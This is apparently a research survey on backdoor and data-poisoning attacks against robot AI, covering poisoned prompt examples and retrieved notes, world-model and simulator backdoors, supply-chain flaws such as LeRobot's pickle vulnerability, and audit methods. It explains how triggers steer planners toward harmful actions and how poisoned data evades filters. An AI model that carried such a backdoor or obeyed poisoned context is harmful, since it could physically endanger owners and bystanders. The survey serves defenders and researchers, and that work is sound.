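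Gadget also reports that Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, said an attacker doesn't need access to a language model, only knowledge of its design and use. The paper assumes the attacker also has the model's weights during training. Both can be true if the attacker works on a downloaded copy of the same open model and never accesses the victim's copy.

Al Nahian and colleagues did not test whether they could remove the backdoor. The ordinary run in the video shows the compromised planner without the trigger word, not a repaired planner. They predict only that compressing or suppressing parts of a model could damage normal planning, because a soft prompt is so small. Discarding the soft prompt would remove the backdoor, since the language model is clean, but the robot would also lose its household training. The owner could then train a new soft prompt on trusted data, which is much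 cheaper than replacing a base model.

### Poisoned examples and retrieved notes

Developers can also adapt a language model without training it, by including worked examples in its prompt. For some robots, each example pairs a request with a short program, and the model writes a similar program for each new request. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) poisoned such examples, by default altering four of the eight in each prompt.

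The attack has two stages. When the user's request contains a trigger word, the model writes a program that calls a function the attacker has already slipped into the robot's software, for instance through an update. The function does its normal job unless the camera detects a particular object, in which case it runs the attacker's code. The function has a harmless-looking name, so someone reading the generated program would not see the malicious code.

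In simulation, the attack worked in 82.5% of cases on ProgPrompt, a household planner, and 83.3% on VoxPoser, which controls an arm. The household robot threw away a mobile phone that its owner had not mentioned. ProgPrompt completed only 16% of its ordinary tasks under the attack and 18% without it. The attack succeeded far more often than the ordinary tasks because the attacker had written the harmful actions in advance and didn't need the language model to plan them.

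Poisoned examples seem to influence a model less if it has been fine-tuned for its task, perhaps because it relies less on the examples. In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested BadChain, an earlier attack of this kind, on fine-tuned models. It succeeded in 20% of cases on a simulated home robot and in 6% to 48% on driving tasks. But the two papers used different attacks and tasks, so fine-tuning may not fully explain the gap between their results.

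Jiao and colleagues' attack uses retrieval, in which a robot looks up relevant notes in a database before deciding what to do. The attacker publishes a fine-tuned model that makes a dangerous decision when a certain word appears in its input. The attacker also adds factually correct notes to the database, written to include that word and match a particular situation. When the robot encounters that situation, it retrieves a note and the word triggers the backdoor, so nobody has to tamper with the user's request.

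With this attack, the simulated home robot put a knife on a bed in every test. Its success at ordinary tasks was 40%, the same as for an honestly fine-tuned model. The driving tests show where the attack can fail. For the nuScenes driving dataset, Jiao and colleagues wrote notes about a grey rubbish bin, a description too general for the database search to pick out reliably. The chance of success is

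P(attack succeeds) = P(system retrieves the note) × P(model makes the bad decision, given the note)

which came to 0.355 × 1.00, or 35.5%. In another driving simulator, they described a red Mazda of a particular model with its hazard lights on. The system then retrieved the notes much more reliably, and the attack succeeded 95% to 100% of the time, depending on the language model. So an attacker has to choose between a common situation, which retrieval may miss, and a rare one, which the robot may never meet.

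Adding two honest notes to the input was enough to make PaLM2 behave mostly normally, but GPT-3.5 still made the dangerous decision almost every time with ten notes.

The trigger can also come from the robot itself. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) describes a backdoor in the written instructions for a language model that controls a four-legged robot. The robot's own recent actions, such as a right turn, trigger the backdoor, and the attacker needs no access to the model's weights or training data. Removing suspicious objects from the room and filtering every request for odd words would not prevent the attack.

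Attackers can also split a backdoor between software and hardware. *HAMLOCK* (2025) splits one between a model and the chip that runs it, so that neither is harmful without the other. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the researchers tested it on image classifiers, not on robots.

### Does dividing the robot into modules help?

A developer can inspect the intermediate outputs of a modular robot. In the MuTRAP test, the plan contained the words "cut" and "hand" before the arm moved. In TrojanRobot, a developer who logged the object names before and after the extra module would see the change. But an end-to-end VLA such as SmolVLA outputs a list of movements that doesn't name the object the arm is about to pick up.

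A person or program still has to do the inspecting, and needs the user's original instruction for comparison. Xie and Wei-Kocsis had a second language model compare each command with the instruction before the car moved. This cut the attack's success rate from 83% to about 20% with little effect on ordinary commands, but it increased the time from instruction to movement from under one second to eight or nine. That delay is too long for a moving vehicle that needs to stop, though an arm that plans once and then works for several minutes could tolerate it. The Binghamton group has built its own plan checker, PROTEA.

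Checking the plan also misses any fault introduced after planning. If a compromised vision model returned the position of a hand when asked for the apple, the plan would still read "cut apple". Catching this error would require a second, independent estimate of the apple's position.

More modules usually mean more suppliers. A robot might depend on a language model, a soft prompt, a set of prompt examples, a database of notes, a vision model and a library of functions, each from a different source. If each had an independent 1% chance of being compromised (an invented figure), the chance that at least one was compromised would be

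1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.059

or about 6%. The comparison with VLAs is less lopsided than this suggests, because a VLA such as SmolVLA also contains other organisations' work, and its users can't easily examine or replace one part separately.

Modularity helps protect a robot only if developers record and check what passes between the components. Otherwise, it adds suppliers without adding protection. A checking model is also one more download, and it is most useful if it comes from a different supplier than the planner, since a publisher who compromised both could train the checker to approve the planner's harmful commands. Xie and Wei-Kocsis used Llama-3-8B as their checker, and two of the four planners they tested were also built on Llama models. The shared supplier didn't matter in their experiment because the backdoor was in the adapter, but it would matter if the backdoor were in the base model.

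## Can safe-looking recordings produce dangerous synthetic training data?

Safe-looking recordings can produce dangerous synthetic data when a developer feeds them through a world model, which predicts what a robot would see next. In one study, changing the colours of a starting image led a world model to generate videos of a robot arm putting a gun in a gift box when the user had asked for a toy. Nobody has yet trained a robot arm on these videos, because their quality is too poor. The same team planted a working backdoor through another kind of world model, but only in a simple navigation task.

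### Why developers use world models

The packing firm has 50 demonstrations and would like thousands, but recording them takes staff time and ties up the arm. It can generate more with a text-conditioned world model, which takes an image of the scene and a written instruction and produces a video of the robot carrying out the instruction. The video contains no motor commands, so a second network, called an inverse dynamics model, estimates the movements that would have produced it. The video and estimated movements together form a synthetic demonstration, which the firm can use like a recorded one.

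An action-conditioned world model predicts the next observation from the current one and a proposed movement. By repeating this step, the model can replace a simulator. Developers can use it to train a policy by trial and error without breaking anything, test a finished policy, or plan a robot's next moves.

Both kinds start from an observation, which often comes from someone else's recordings.

### How a harmless recording leads to a dangerous video

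In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (June 2026, revised October), Rathbun, Agha and colleagues assume that the attacker sells or uploads recordings of people steering a robot. The people perform every task safely, and a policy trained directly on the recordings would be safe too. The attacker changes only the images, and the changes take effect only when a world model processes them. Direct poisoning, by contrast, puts the wrong movement in the recording, where an inspector could find it.

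The attack on text-conditioned models is called visual prompt hijacking. Like SmolVLA's action expert, the world model starts from noise and repeatedly computes a direction to refine it. The attacker finds the directions the model would compute for a dangerous instruction, such as putting a bomb in the gift box, then adjusts the image's colours until the model computes similar directions when given the user's harmless instruction.

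This calculation requires the model's weights. Rathbun and colleagues had the exact weights because they attacked a copy of Cosmos-Predict 2.5 that they had fine-tuned themselves. Anyone can download the public version's weights, but an image prepared with them might work less well on a copy that a firm has fine-tuned privately. The team also chose fairly large colour changes and expects later attacks to be harder to see.

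The researchers built three scenes in the LIBERO simulator, each with objects the robot should not pick up for the task: weapons among toys for a gift box, oil and cardboard near a stove, and metal objects near a plate that was going into a microwave. For each of nine dangerous objects, they made five altered images, generated four videos from each, and judged the results by eye. They varied the camera angle and how precisely the user's prompt described the correct object (for example, "toy train" or "blue and red toy train"). The table gives the share of the 20 videos in which the arm did the dangerous task.

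| Object | Unfamiliar angle, vague prompt | Unfamiliar angle, specific prompt | Familiar angle, vague prompt | Familiar angle, specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 20% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Dynamite | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Gun | 100% | 95% | 50% | 10% |
| Oil | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Cardboard | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cereal box | 90% | 65% | 5% | 0% |
| Fork | 25% | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| Knife | 20% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
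| Grater | 55% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Average | 42% | 26% | 15% | 4% |

With unaltered images, the model generated the dangerous task only with the gun, in 10% of videos from the unfamiliar angle and 5% from the familiar one. Since 5% is a single video, the last column contains clear evidence of an attack only for the grater.

The developer writes the prompt, but the data provider chooses where to put the camera. The unfamiliar angle was very close to the familiar one, so a malicious provider could probably use it without raising suspicion. The second column covers this angle with careful prompts, and there the attack worked 26% of the time on average. Training the world model on footage from that angle first should make the attack harder.

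Some objects were much easier to exploit than others. In the microwave scene, the attack worked less well on the small fork and knife than on the grater. In the stove scene, the model had learned from LIBERO that the arm always picks up a skillet or a moka pot, and the attack often failed to override this pattern.

In many successful videos, the dangerous object changed into the one the user had requested. For example, a cheese grater became a steak just before the arm picked it up. Rathbun and colleagues counted this as a success because the arm had moved to where the grater really was. What a policy would learn from such a video is less clear, since the later frames show a robot correctly handling a steak.

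Many failed attacks still spoiled the video, for example by making a chicken breast appear in the gripper. An attacker who only wants to ruin the training data may therefore succeed more easily. *BadWorld* (2026) describes image changes designed to disrupt video world models whatever commands follow.

### Would a robot learn from these videos?

Rathbun and colleagues could not complete the next step, training a VLA on the generated videos. In the videos, objects appeared from nowhere or the arm grasped them in impossible ways. The inverse dynamics model also made much larger errors in the new scenes, even though they had fine-tuned it on all of LIBERO. They suspect that using only one camera view contributed to this. An honest developer would face the same problems, so this set-up is not yet much use to attackers or developers.

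Better video generators would remove that obstacle, and they may not be harder to attack. In *When World Models Dream Wrong*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) attacked two generators of driving videos by manipulating the road maps and object positions that guide them. Human raters judged the targeted attack successful in 41% of videos from DriveDreamer and 55% of those from its more capable successor, DriveDreamer2.

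They also added 800 frames from attacked DriveDreamer videos to an object detector's training data. The detector's accuracy score was 29.8, compared with 30.9 when the added videos were clean and 30.2 with no synthetic data. These differences are small and concern general accuracy, so they don't show that a robot would learn a particular dangerous task.

### Can a filter catch the bad videos?

A developer could check generated videos before training on them, but the existing tools are unreliable. Cosmos's built-in guardrail models did not block a direct request to "pick up the handgun". They also failed to block the attacked videos, even visibly degraded ones.

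Rathbun and colleagues then tried Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, on ten videos for each object, all showing the arm picking up the dangerous item. It labelled 60 of the 90 correctly, including every video with oil or cardboard but only one of the ten with a fork. The test included no harmless videos, so it doesn't show how many good demonstrations such a filter would throw away.

In the driving study, GPT-5 judged 30% of the targeted attacks on DriveDreamer2 successful, while human raters judged 55% successful. Guo and colleagues think GPT-5 relied too much on how individual frames looked. In one video it missed, an oncoming bus gradually turned into a truck.

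Objects that change identity are a problem for any filter that checks what the arm is holding, because the filter may detect a steak where the original image shows a grater. Tracing the gripper's path over the original image might work better, but it would require more accurate estimates of the arm's movements than Rathbun and colleagues could get.

Even a mediocre filter could help, though. Suppose the firm generates 1,000 videos, 5% of them from altered images, the attack works 26% of the time, and the filter misses a third of the dangerous results. The number left in the training set is about

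1,000 × 0.05 × 0.26 × 0.33 ≈ 4

or 0.4%. Even with 1% of the demonstrations directly poisoned, GoBA rarely got a robot to complete the attacker's task. Four imperfect videos in 1,000 would probably achieve less, although no one has tested this.

### A backdoor learned inside a world model

Transition hijacking, the attack on action-conditioned models, alters a starting image so that the model's predictions deteriorate unless the policy takes an action the attacker has chosen. A policy trained in the model is rewarded for approaching its goal, so it learns to take the chosen action whenever it sees the trigger.

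Rathbun and colleagues tested this with Dino World Model, a small model, on a task where an agent must get past a wall. They altered 5% of the starting states. Without the trigger, the resulting policies performed as well as policies trained on unaltered data. With it, they headed for the bottom right corner, as the attacker intended, and failed the task. This demonstrates the whole attack, from altered images to hidden behaviour, but only for an agent that moves in two dimensions and handles no objects.

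The attack also degraded the predictions of a larger Cosmos model on recordings from real robots, but the researchers did not train a policy in that model. Another world model, r2Dreamer, was much more resistant. The attack worked on it only after the researchers raised the poisoning rate to 25% and added a step that exploited the model's estimates of future reward.

In a November follow-up, *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor with a related attack, but the results were largely inconclusive. They had more success against world models used for testing. When they altered the starting image, r2Dreamer ranked the wrong sequence of actions above the right one in 63% to 90% of cases, depending on the task. A developer who relied on such a test could approve a bad policy.

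They also found a partial defence. A world model's encoder compresses each image into a set of numbers, and its predictor uses them to predict what happens next. If an altered image of one situation gets the same numbers as an image of another, the predictor can't predict both outcomes correctly, however well it has been trained. They therefore trained the encoder to give altered images nearly the same numbers as the originals. This reduced the wrong rankings to between 7% and 15%, and almost fully restored planning in two small world models. On Cosmos 3, a large model trained on real robot data, the protection was only partial.

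### When the world model itself is compromised

Developers may keep updating a world model with records from their own robots, each containing a state, an action and the resulting state. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume an attacker who can alter only the resulting state, in up to 10% of 5,000 such records. Their method, SWAAP, searches for a slightly inaccurate world model that would make the robot plan badly. It then alters the records so that ordinary fine-tuning pushes the developers' model towards the inaccurate one.

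In simulation, a humanoid's walking score fell from 868 to 775, and a four-legged robot's running score fell from 637 to 478. Directly installing the inaccurate model cut these scores to 307 and 270, so the poisoned records did only part of the intended damage. On one pushing task, random changes to the records did more harm than SWAAP's changes did.

The changes were hard to detect. On two tasks, a detector that looked for unexpected transitions scored 0.51 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Discarding the records that fitted worst made the attack stronger, and Hu and colleagues suspect this removed honest records. Their main experiments assume an attacker who knows the model's weights and can edit its compressed states, which is harder to arrange than editing camera images. The attack lowers the robot's performance but doesn't teach it a chosen behaviour.

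A malicious publisher can do more. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) built a backdoored world model. Its trigger puts the model in a particular internal state, from which it predicts that every action except the attacker's will end badly. A user who trains a new controller in this model unknowingly teaches it to choose the attacker's action, even with entirely clean data.

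On a simulated walking task, the controller scored 961 without the trigger and 42 with it. A controller trained in a clean world model scored 940 with or without the trigger. Three of the four poisoned models looked normal when checked with clean data. Moderate fine-tuning left the backdoor in place, and fine-tuning heavy enough to remove it cut the score without the trigger by about a third.

That backdoor stopped working as soon as the trigger disappeared, but Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanWorld*, trained one to persist. Their trigger was a magenta sphere that the simulator showed for about 16% of each episode. In two of the four tasks they examined most closely, the robot kept moving almost exactly in the attacker's chosen direction after the sphere vanished, until the episode ended. In TD-MPC2, a different type of world model, most of the attacker's control ended when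 the sphere vanished.

### Untrusted simulators

A conventional simulator can also plant a backdoor, as Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* with an attack called Daze. The simulator occasionally shows the trigger during training. If the policy responds with any action other than the one the attacker wants, the simulator replaces the policy's next few actions with random ones. Otherwise, the simulation continues normally.

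Let V be the score the policy can expect if it keeps control, and U the score it can expect after a spell of random movement. In almost any useful task,

V > U

so a policy trained to maximise its score learns to take the attacker's action. The simulator doesn't need to know the task or see the rewards, which developers often calculate in their own code.

On three simulated control tasks, with the trigger shown in 1% of steps, the policies took the attacker's action 92% to 98% of the time and kept roughly their normal performance. The researchers also transferred policies to real robots. When the trigger appeared, a wheeled Turtlebot accelerated into another robot at a crossing, and a Fetch robot carrying a ball turned sharply, crashed and dropped it. The researchers reported no success rate for these demonstrations, but the robots physically collided with things, which the backdoored arms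 described earlier did not do.

A developer watching the training might not notice anything wrong, because Daze's random movements could pass for domain randomisation. In this common practice, simulators deliberately vary appearances and disturb movements so that policies can cope with the real world.

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues recommend using simulators whose code developers can inspect, but warn that inspection can miss things. This advice is hard to apply to a world model because its behaviour depends on learned weights, which nobody can read like code. A developer could compare the model's predictions with real recordings, but this would reveal a backdoor like the one in *When the World Lies* only if the recordings contained the trigger.

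## Has any of this happened outside the laboratory?

As of 5 December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a poisoned VLA, robot dataset or robot policy in real use. Researchers have found serious flaws in the ordinary software that runs robots and loads models, and have shown on their own equipment that some of these flaws let an intruder take control. Attackers have also targeted Hugging Face and its users, but no known case involved a robot.

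News coverage sometimes presents such flaws as attacks. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use. A demonstrated exploit shows that the weakness can be used, usually on the researcher's own machine, while an attack in the wild has a real victim. Despite its headline, TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* describes vulnerabilities that the developers had already fixed, and as of December 2025 there was no evidence that anyone had abused them. The backdoored robots described so far were all demonstrations.

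### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

Even when a backdoor's trigger appears, the result may look like an ordinary failure. An owner who sees the arm drop something will probably restart the robot or record more demonstrations rather than call a security researcher.

An investigator might find little evidence of a poisoned model. VicOne's *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical* points out that such a model may contain no unusual code, cause no suspicious network traffic and set off no integrity alerts. VicOne, which sells security products, discusses a backdoored model arriving in a robot's software update only as a possibility.

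Suppose that n compromised models are in use, and that each has an independent chance r of being discovered and publicly reported. The chance of hearing nothing is

P(no reports) = (1 − r)ⁿ

If r were 5% and n were 10 (both invented figures), the chance of no reported incidents would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, even with ten compromised models in use.

The security company IOActive (2026) says its staff examined more than a dozen robots in 2017, found nearly 50 vulnerabilities and exploited industrial arms designed to work beside people. But looking for software flaws would not normally reveal whether a neural network has been trained to misbehave when it sees a particular object, such as a mug on the table.

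There may also be few attacks to find, because an attacker who wants to control a robot has easier options than poisoning its model. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports on a public database of robot flaws that a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched on 2 December. An attacker could exploit 167 of its 255 robot-specific flaws over a network without logging in or needing any action by the user. About half of the 255 (127) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the entries for AI software. The group judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this was its own analysis and not a count of attacks.

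### Flaws in Unitree's robots

Unitree is a Chinese company whose robot dogs and humanoids are used in laboratories, homes and some police forces. Its Go1 robot dog had a "backdoor" in the older sense of a hidden way to reach the machine remotely, unrelated to neural networks. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), anyone who found the web service behind it could see where the dogs were and watch live video from any that were online. If the owner hadn't changed the default password on the dog's computer, an intruder could also take full control.

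Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre discovered the hidden access on their own robot dogs and confirmed it on each other's, so it is a demonstrated exploit. It resembles a supply-chain compromise more closely than most flaws found in robots, because buyers received the robots with the access already in place.

In September 2025, researchers disclosed another flaw, called UniPwn, in Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. ZME Science explains that owners set up the robot's Wi-Fi over Bluetooth. The robots protected this connection with a key built into their software, but the key had been online for months. Anyone within Bluetooth range could therefore run their own code with full control of the robot's computer. An attacker with that much control could probably replace the robot's policy, however carefully its developer had trained it.

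Makris said that an infected robot could search for others nearby and infect them automatically. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* warns that an attacker could take over a whole fleet this way. Nobody has reported such an outbreak.

Makris, Finisterre and Víctor Mayoral-Vilches also found that the G1 regularly sent data to servers in China without notifying its owner. The robot's own software sent the data, not an intruder. The data included battery levels, the forces in the joints and the robot's location. ZME Science reports that the robot also sent microphone and camera feeds, but Recorded Future says only that the data potentially included audio and video.

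The researchers measured two connections, at 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second. Running all day at those rates, the robot would send

(1.03 + 0.39) × 86,400 / 8 ≈ 15,300 megabytes

or about 15 gigabytes. The true amount may be much lower, because both accounts also describe the robot as sending data every few minutes. The researchers argue that someone could use these channels for surveillance. They did not show that anyone had.

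Unitree had not responded publicly when ZME Science wrote about the findings, and Mayoral-Vilches said the company had ignored repeated warnings. It reacted faster to the next discovery, a different way to take over a G1 through Bluetooth, without a password, which Olivier Laflamme published in August 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree had already closed one of the gaps in its online service in July and paid Laflamme $6,700 in rewards. Laflamme says that robot software released on 1 September reportedly blocks the attack, though he hasn't tested it. He also showed that one hacked G1 could pass the attack to another, but he demonstrated this only with two robots in one room.

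### The flaw in LeRobot

LeRobot's policy server, which runs the model on a separate computer, was more directly connected to VLAs. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* reports that running the policy separately from the robot's movements roughly halved the time needed to complete tasks.

The server and the robot's own program exchanged observations and movements in pickle, a Python format for saving and loading data. A pickle file can also contain instructions, including harmful ones, which a program may carry out when it opens the file. Using pickle may be acceptable when there is good reason to trust the sender, but LeRobot did not check who had sent a message or encrypt the connection.

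MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026) is the official record of CVE-2026-25874, a flaw in every version of LeRobot through 0.5.1. Anyone who could reach the policy server over a network could run their own code on it, and the program on the robot's side had the same weakness.

The developer's setup determined who could reach the server. The example commands in Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference*, part of LeRobot's documentation, start a server that accepts connections only from the same computer, so a developer who copied them exactly would not have exposed it to the network. But the guide also covers connecting from another machine, which a firm would need if its robot's computer were too weak to run the model. An infected laptop on the same office network could then have reached the server.

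An attacker who controlled the server could send the robot any movement its motors would accept, without needing a trigger or poisoned data. Tech Times' *ICRA 2026 Day 2* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, considers the flaw especially serious for this reason. The Hacker News lists stolen and corrupted model files among the other possible consequences. An intruder could therefore replace a clean policy with a backdoored one after training, and a developer who had checked every recording and the base model would have no reason to suspect it.

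The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 in the record. The score is based on serious damage to the vulnerable software and none to connected systems, and an optional field for human safety is blank, so it doesn't measure the physical danger. It also doesn't show that anyone has used the flaw against a victim.

Valentin Lobstein, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, confirmed that the exploit worked on LeRobot 0.4.3. In April 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded only a proof of concept, meaning a demonstrated exploit. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-25874* lists an estimated 0.2% chance that attackers will use the flaw in the next 30 days.

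OECD's *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote Code Execution* classifies the flaw as an AI incident, although nobody has reported an attack that exploited it. The machine-written explanation describes harm as "either occurring or highly likely if exploited", which groups harm that is already happening with harm that would probably follow an attack. A researcher who used such entries to count attacks on robots would count this flaw as an attack.

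The fix took months. According to The Hacker News, another researcher had reported the same flaw in December 2025, and LeRobot's team replied in January that this experimental part of the code needed an almost complete rewrite. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, said that security in deployment hadn't been a strong focus because people had mainly used LeRobot for research. Lobstein also found comments in the code that made a security checker skip the risky lines.

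Tech Times reported on 2 June 2026 that the developers had written a fix and planned to include it in version 0.6.0. That version came out on 7 July and probably contains the fix, but the public evidence does not confirm this. The announcement, Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), covers new models, benchmarks and training tools and does not mention the flaw, but it refers readers to separate release notes for the full list of changes.

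The vulnerability databases don't show whether version 0.6.0 is affected. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) still listed 0.5.1 as the last affected version on 16 July, but OSV generates its entry from the official record, and the available version of that record dates from 23 June, before 0.6.0 came out. Developers should check that their installed version includes the fix, and keep the policy server off shared networks until they have.

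### Malicious files on model hubs

Pickle is also a common format for sharing trained models, so a downloaded model can carry the same risk as the messages in LeRobot. Any malicious code runs when the developer opens the file, before any robot moves. It might steal passwords or give the attacker access to the firm's network.

Such code can also change the model. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes Sleepy Pickle, a technique in which code hidden in the file compromises the model to harm the people who later use it. The security company demonstrated three such attacks and did not report them as attacks in the wild.

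A scanner can search a pickle file for suspicious instructions. A backdoor trained into a model, like the one in INFUSE, is harder to spot because the file contains no malicious code and the harmful behaviour is spread over millions of ordinary-looking weights.

Hugging Face created the safetensors format as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file holds a model's weights and a description of how they are arranged, but no executable code, so opening it should not run any. The file can still contain a backdoored model, however, because the backdoor is in the weights. The format also does not show who made the file, which has to be established through signatures and records of origin.

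Safetensors also protects only the weights, and a model usually comes with other files. Several popular libraries for loading models have had flaws that let these files run code. Even with their policies saved as safetensors, LeRobot's users could still run a server that accepted pickle messages from strangers.

| Library | What it loads | How a malicious model could run code | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
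| Transformers | Language models and many others | Through its configuration file, if the user had also installed an optional package | Version 5.3.0 |
| Diffusers | Models that generate images, video and audio | Through custom code that the safety check missed | Version 0.38.0, May 2026 |
| NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok | Research models from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple | Through descriptive data that the libraries treated as code | By the end of July 2025 |

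The first two flaws are more troubling because they bypassed a setting meant to block unreviewed code. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* reports an estimated 232 million downloads of the affected versions of Transformers in six months. This figure doesn't measure how many machines were vulnerable, because one machine may download a library many times and not every user had the optional package.

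According to The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026), the second case happened because Diffusers checked a model for custom code in one step and downloaded the files in another, so the download could include unchecked code. Video world models are often built on diffusion models too, so developers who make synthetic training data may have this library installed without thinking of it as robot software.

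Besides these vulnerabilities, there have been real attacks on model hubs. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, mentions an intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems through their dataset processing and a malicious repository that posed as OpenAI's. Neither is known to have altered a robot dataset or policy. But by June 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 58,000 community robot datasets, and an intruder able to edit them could poison recordings made by honest contributors.

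A firm can greatly reduce the risk from malicious code by keeping its libraries up to date, using safetensors and opening new models on a computer that holds no passwords or customer data. These precautions would not reveal what a backdoored model does when its trigger appears.

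## Can tampering be found before the robot is deployed?

A developer can catch crude tampering before deployment, but no published test shows a reliable way to find a well-made backdoor in a VLA. Simple checks on the training recordings would expose some poisoned data, particularly where the attacker edited files instead of recording a real robot. Most scanners for trained models were designed for image classifiers, and they miss some backdoors even in those. Signatures and component lists show where a file came from, but a publisher can still sign a model that contains a backdoor.

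### What poisoned recordings look like

The packing firm can start with the demonstrations, because a person can watch them. The largest training set in Bühler and Schutera's Lego experiment had 323 recordings of 15 seconds each, so watching all of them would take about 80 minutes. The poisoned ones would be easy to spot, and a short program could flag their frozen video, odd word and constant commands. Even at 30 frames a second, the LeRobot community collection is about 98 hours of video, which one person could watch in about two and a half working weeks.

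Watching a sample is much less reliable when there are few poisoned recordings. If M of N recordings are poisoned and an auditor watches n of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned recording is roughly

1 − (1 − M/N)ⁿ

If the auditor watches 100 randomly chosen episodes from the community collection, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned episode is about 63% when the collection contains 230 of them and about 1% when it contains three.

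Someone watching the video also can't see the recorded commands, which the policy learns to reproduce. In several experiments, the attacker changed only those commands. In SilentDrift, Xu and colleagues took successful recordings and added the trigger to some of the images and a gradual error to the matching commands. The video still shows the arm reaching its target, but the altered commands would take it somewhere else.

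An auditor could look for that disagreement. If x is the gripper's recorded position and u is the commanded change in position, an honest recording should roughly satisfy

xₜ₊₁ ≈ xₜ + uₜ

Motors lag behind their commands, so small gaps are normal, and the firm would have to measure their usual size in its own recordings. A gap that keeps growing in one direction would be worth investigating. For arms whose commands are target positions, the auditor would check that the joints approach the targets, which they never do in Bühler and Schutera's frozen episodes.

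Xu and colleagues argue that standard motion filters would catch older attacks, such as a sudden gripper release, because these cause jumps in speed or acceleration. Their own attack introduces error gradually and is designed to pass such filters. But they report no detection rates for either kind of attack, and a filter that checks only smoothness is a weaker test than comparing the commands with where the arm went.

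Neither test would help if the attacker recorded a real arm doing the wrong thing. For INFUSE, the backdoor built to outlast fine-tuning, Zhou and colleagues put the trigger object in the scene and recorded new demonstrations, so the movements were physically plausible throughout. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes a compromise between editing and re-recording, in which the attacker alters only one segment of each poisoned demonstration and keeps that motion within what the arm can physically do.

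Huang and colleagues poisoned their data with successful runs of a different task, but kept the original instructions. The robot moves flawlessly in these recordings, so the only signs of tampering are the trigger object and the mismatch between the robot's actions and the instruction. A person could notice the mismatch, and perhaps a vision-language model could too. But in a community collection, where labelling mistakes are common, five such recordings in 500 would look like ordinary errors.

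Kalra and colleagues' attack on the simulated racing car leaves even less evidence, because every recorded action is correct. The trigger is a patch covering 9 of the 9,216 pixels in a frame. It appears only when the driver accelerates, which happens in about 46% of all frames, and this correlation makes the attack detectable. A program could search for small image regions that predict the action suspiciously well. On a robot arm, this search would raise many false alarms, since a cup between the gripper's fingers also predicts that the gripper is about to close.

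| How the attacker made the recording | What an auditor could find | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Froze the video and repeated one command (Bühler and Schutera) | Identical frames, constant commands, an odd word | Watching a small sample |
| Kept the video and edited the commands (Xu and colleagues) | Commands that disagree with the arm's recorded path | Watching the video; checking only for jerky motion |
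| Recorded a real run of another task (Huang and colleagues) | A task that doesn't match the instruction | Any check on the motion alone |
| Added a patch to correctly labelled frames (Kalra and colleagues) | A small pattern that always accompanies one action | Checking the actions |
| Changed the colours of safe recordings to mislead a world model (Rathbun and colleagues) | Unusual colours | Checking the actions or the instructions |

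Rathbun and colleagues designed the attack in the last row to defeat this kind of audit. The dangerous behaviour appears only in the videos that a world model generates, so a firm that uses world models would have to audit those videos too.

The middle column of the table is mostly inferred from how each attack works, because auditing has rarely been tested on poisoned robot data. Bühler and Schutera recommend dataset audits and a search for anomalous movements, but leave both to future work. The most obvious missing measurement, which they also name, is how few poisoned episodes an auditor can still detect as a dataset grows.

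### Filters borrowed from other fields

Researchers have tested automatic filters for poisoned data mainly on classifiers. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes a leading method called spectral signatures. The developer trains a model on the suspect data and records the list of numbers hᵢ that it computes internally for each example i. If μ is the average of these lists and v is the direction in which they vary most, each example gets the score

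sᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)²

and the developer removes the examples with the highest scores. This works when the trigger is what sets the poisoned examples apart most strongly. A related method, activation clustering, sorts the internal numbers into groups and looks for a group that doesn't belong.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two filters for poisoned data, can both fail badly. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) tested them on a system that recognises spoken commands. Activation clustering removed 4% of the poisoned recordings and 24% of the harmless ones, which is worse than removing recordings at random. Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisoned recordings and 43% of the harmless ones. The attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time after either filter.

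The result for spectral signatures is less surprising given that an attack can need very little poisoned data. Suppose an attacker adds ten poisoned episodes to the firm's 320 clean ones, and the filter performs as it did on speech. It would discard nearly half the recordings and leave about three poisoned episodes among 182 clean ones. Three were enough to disable the Lego robot, where they made up a smaller share of the data, so the attack could still work.

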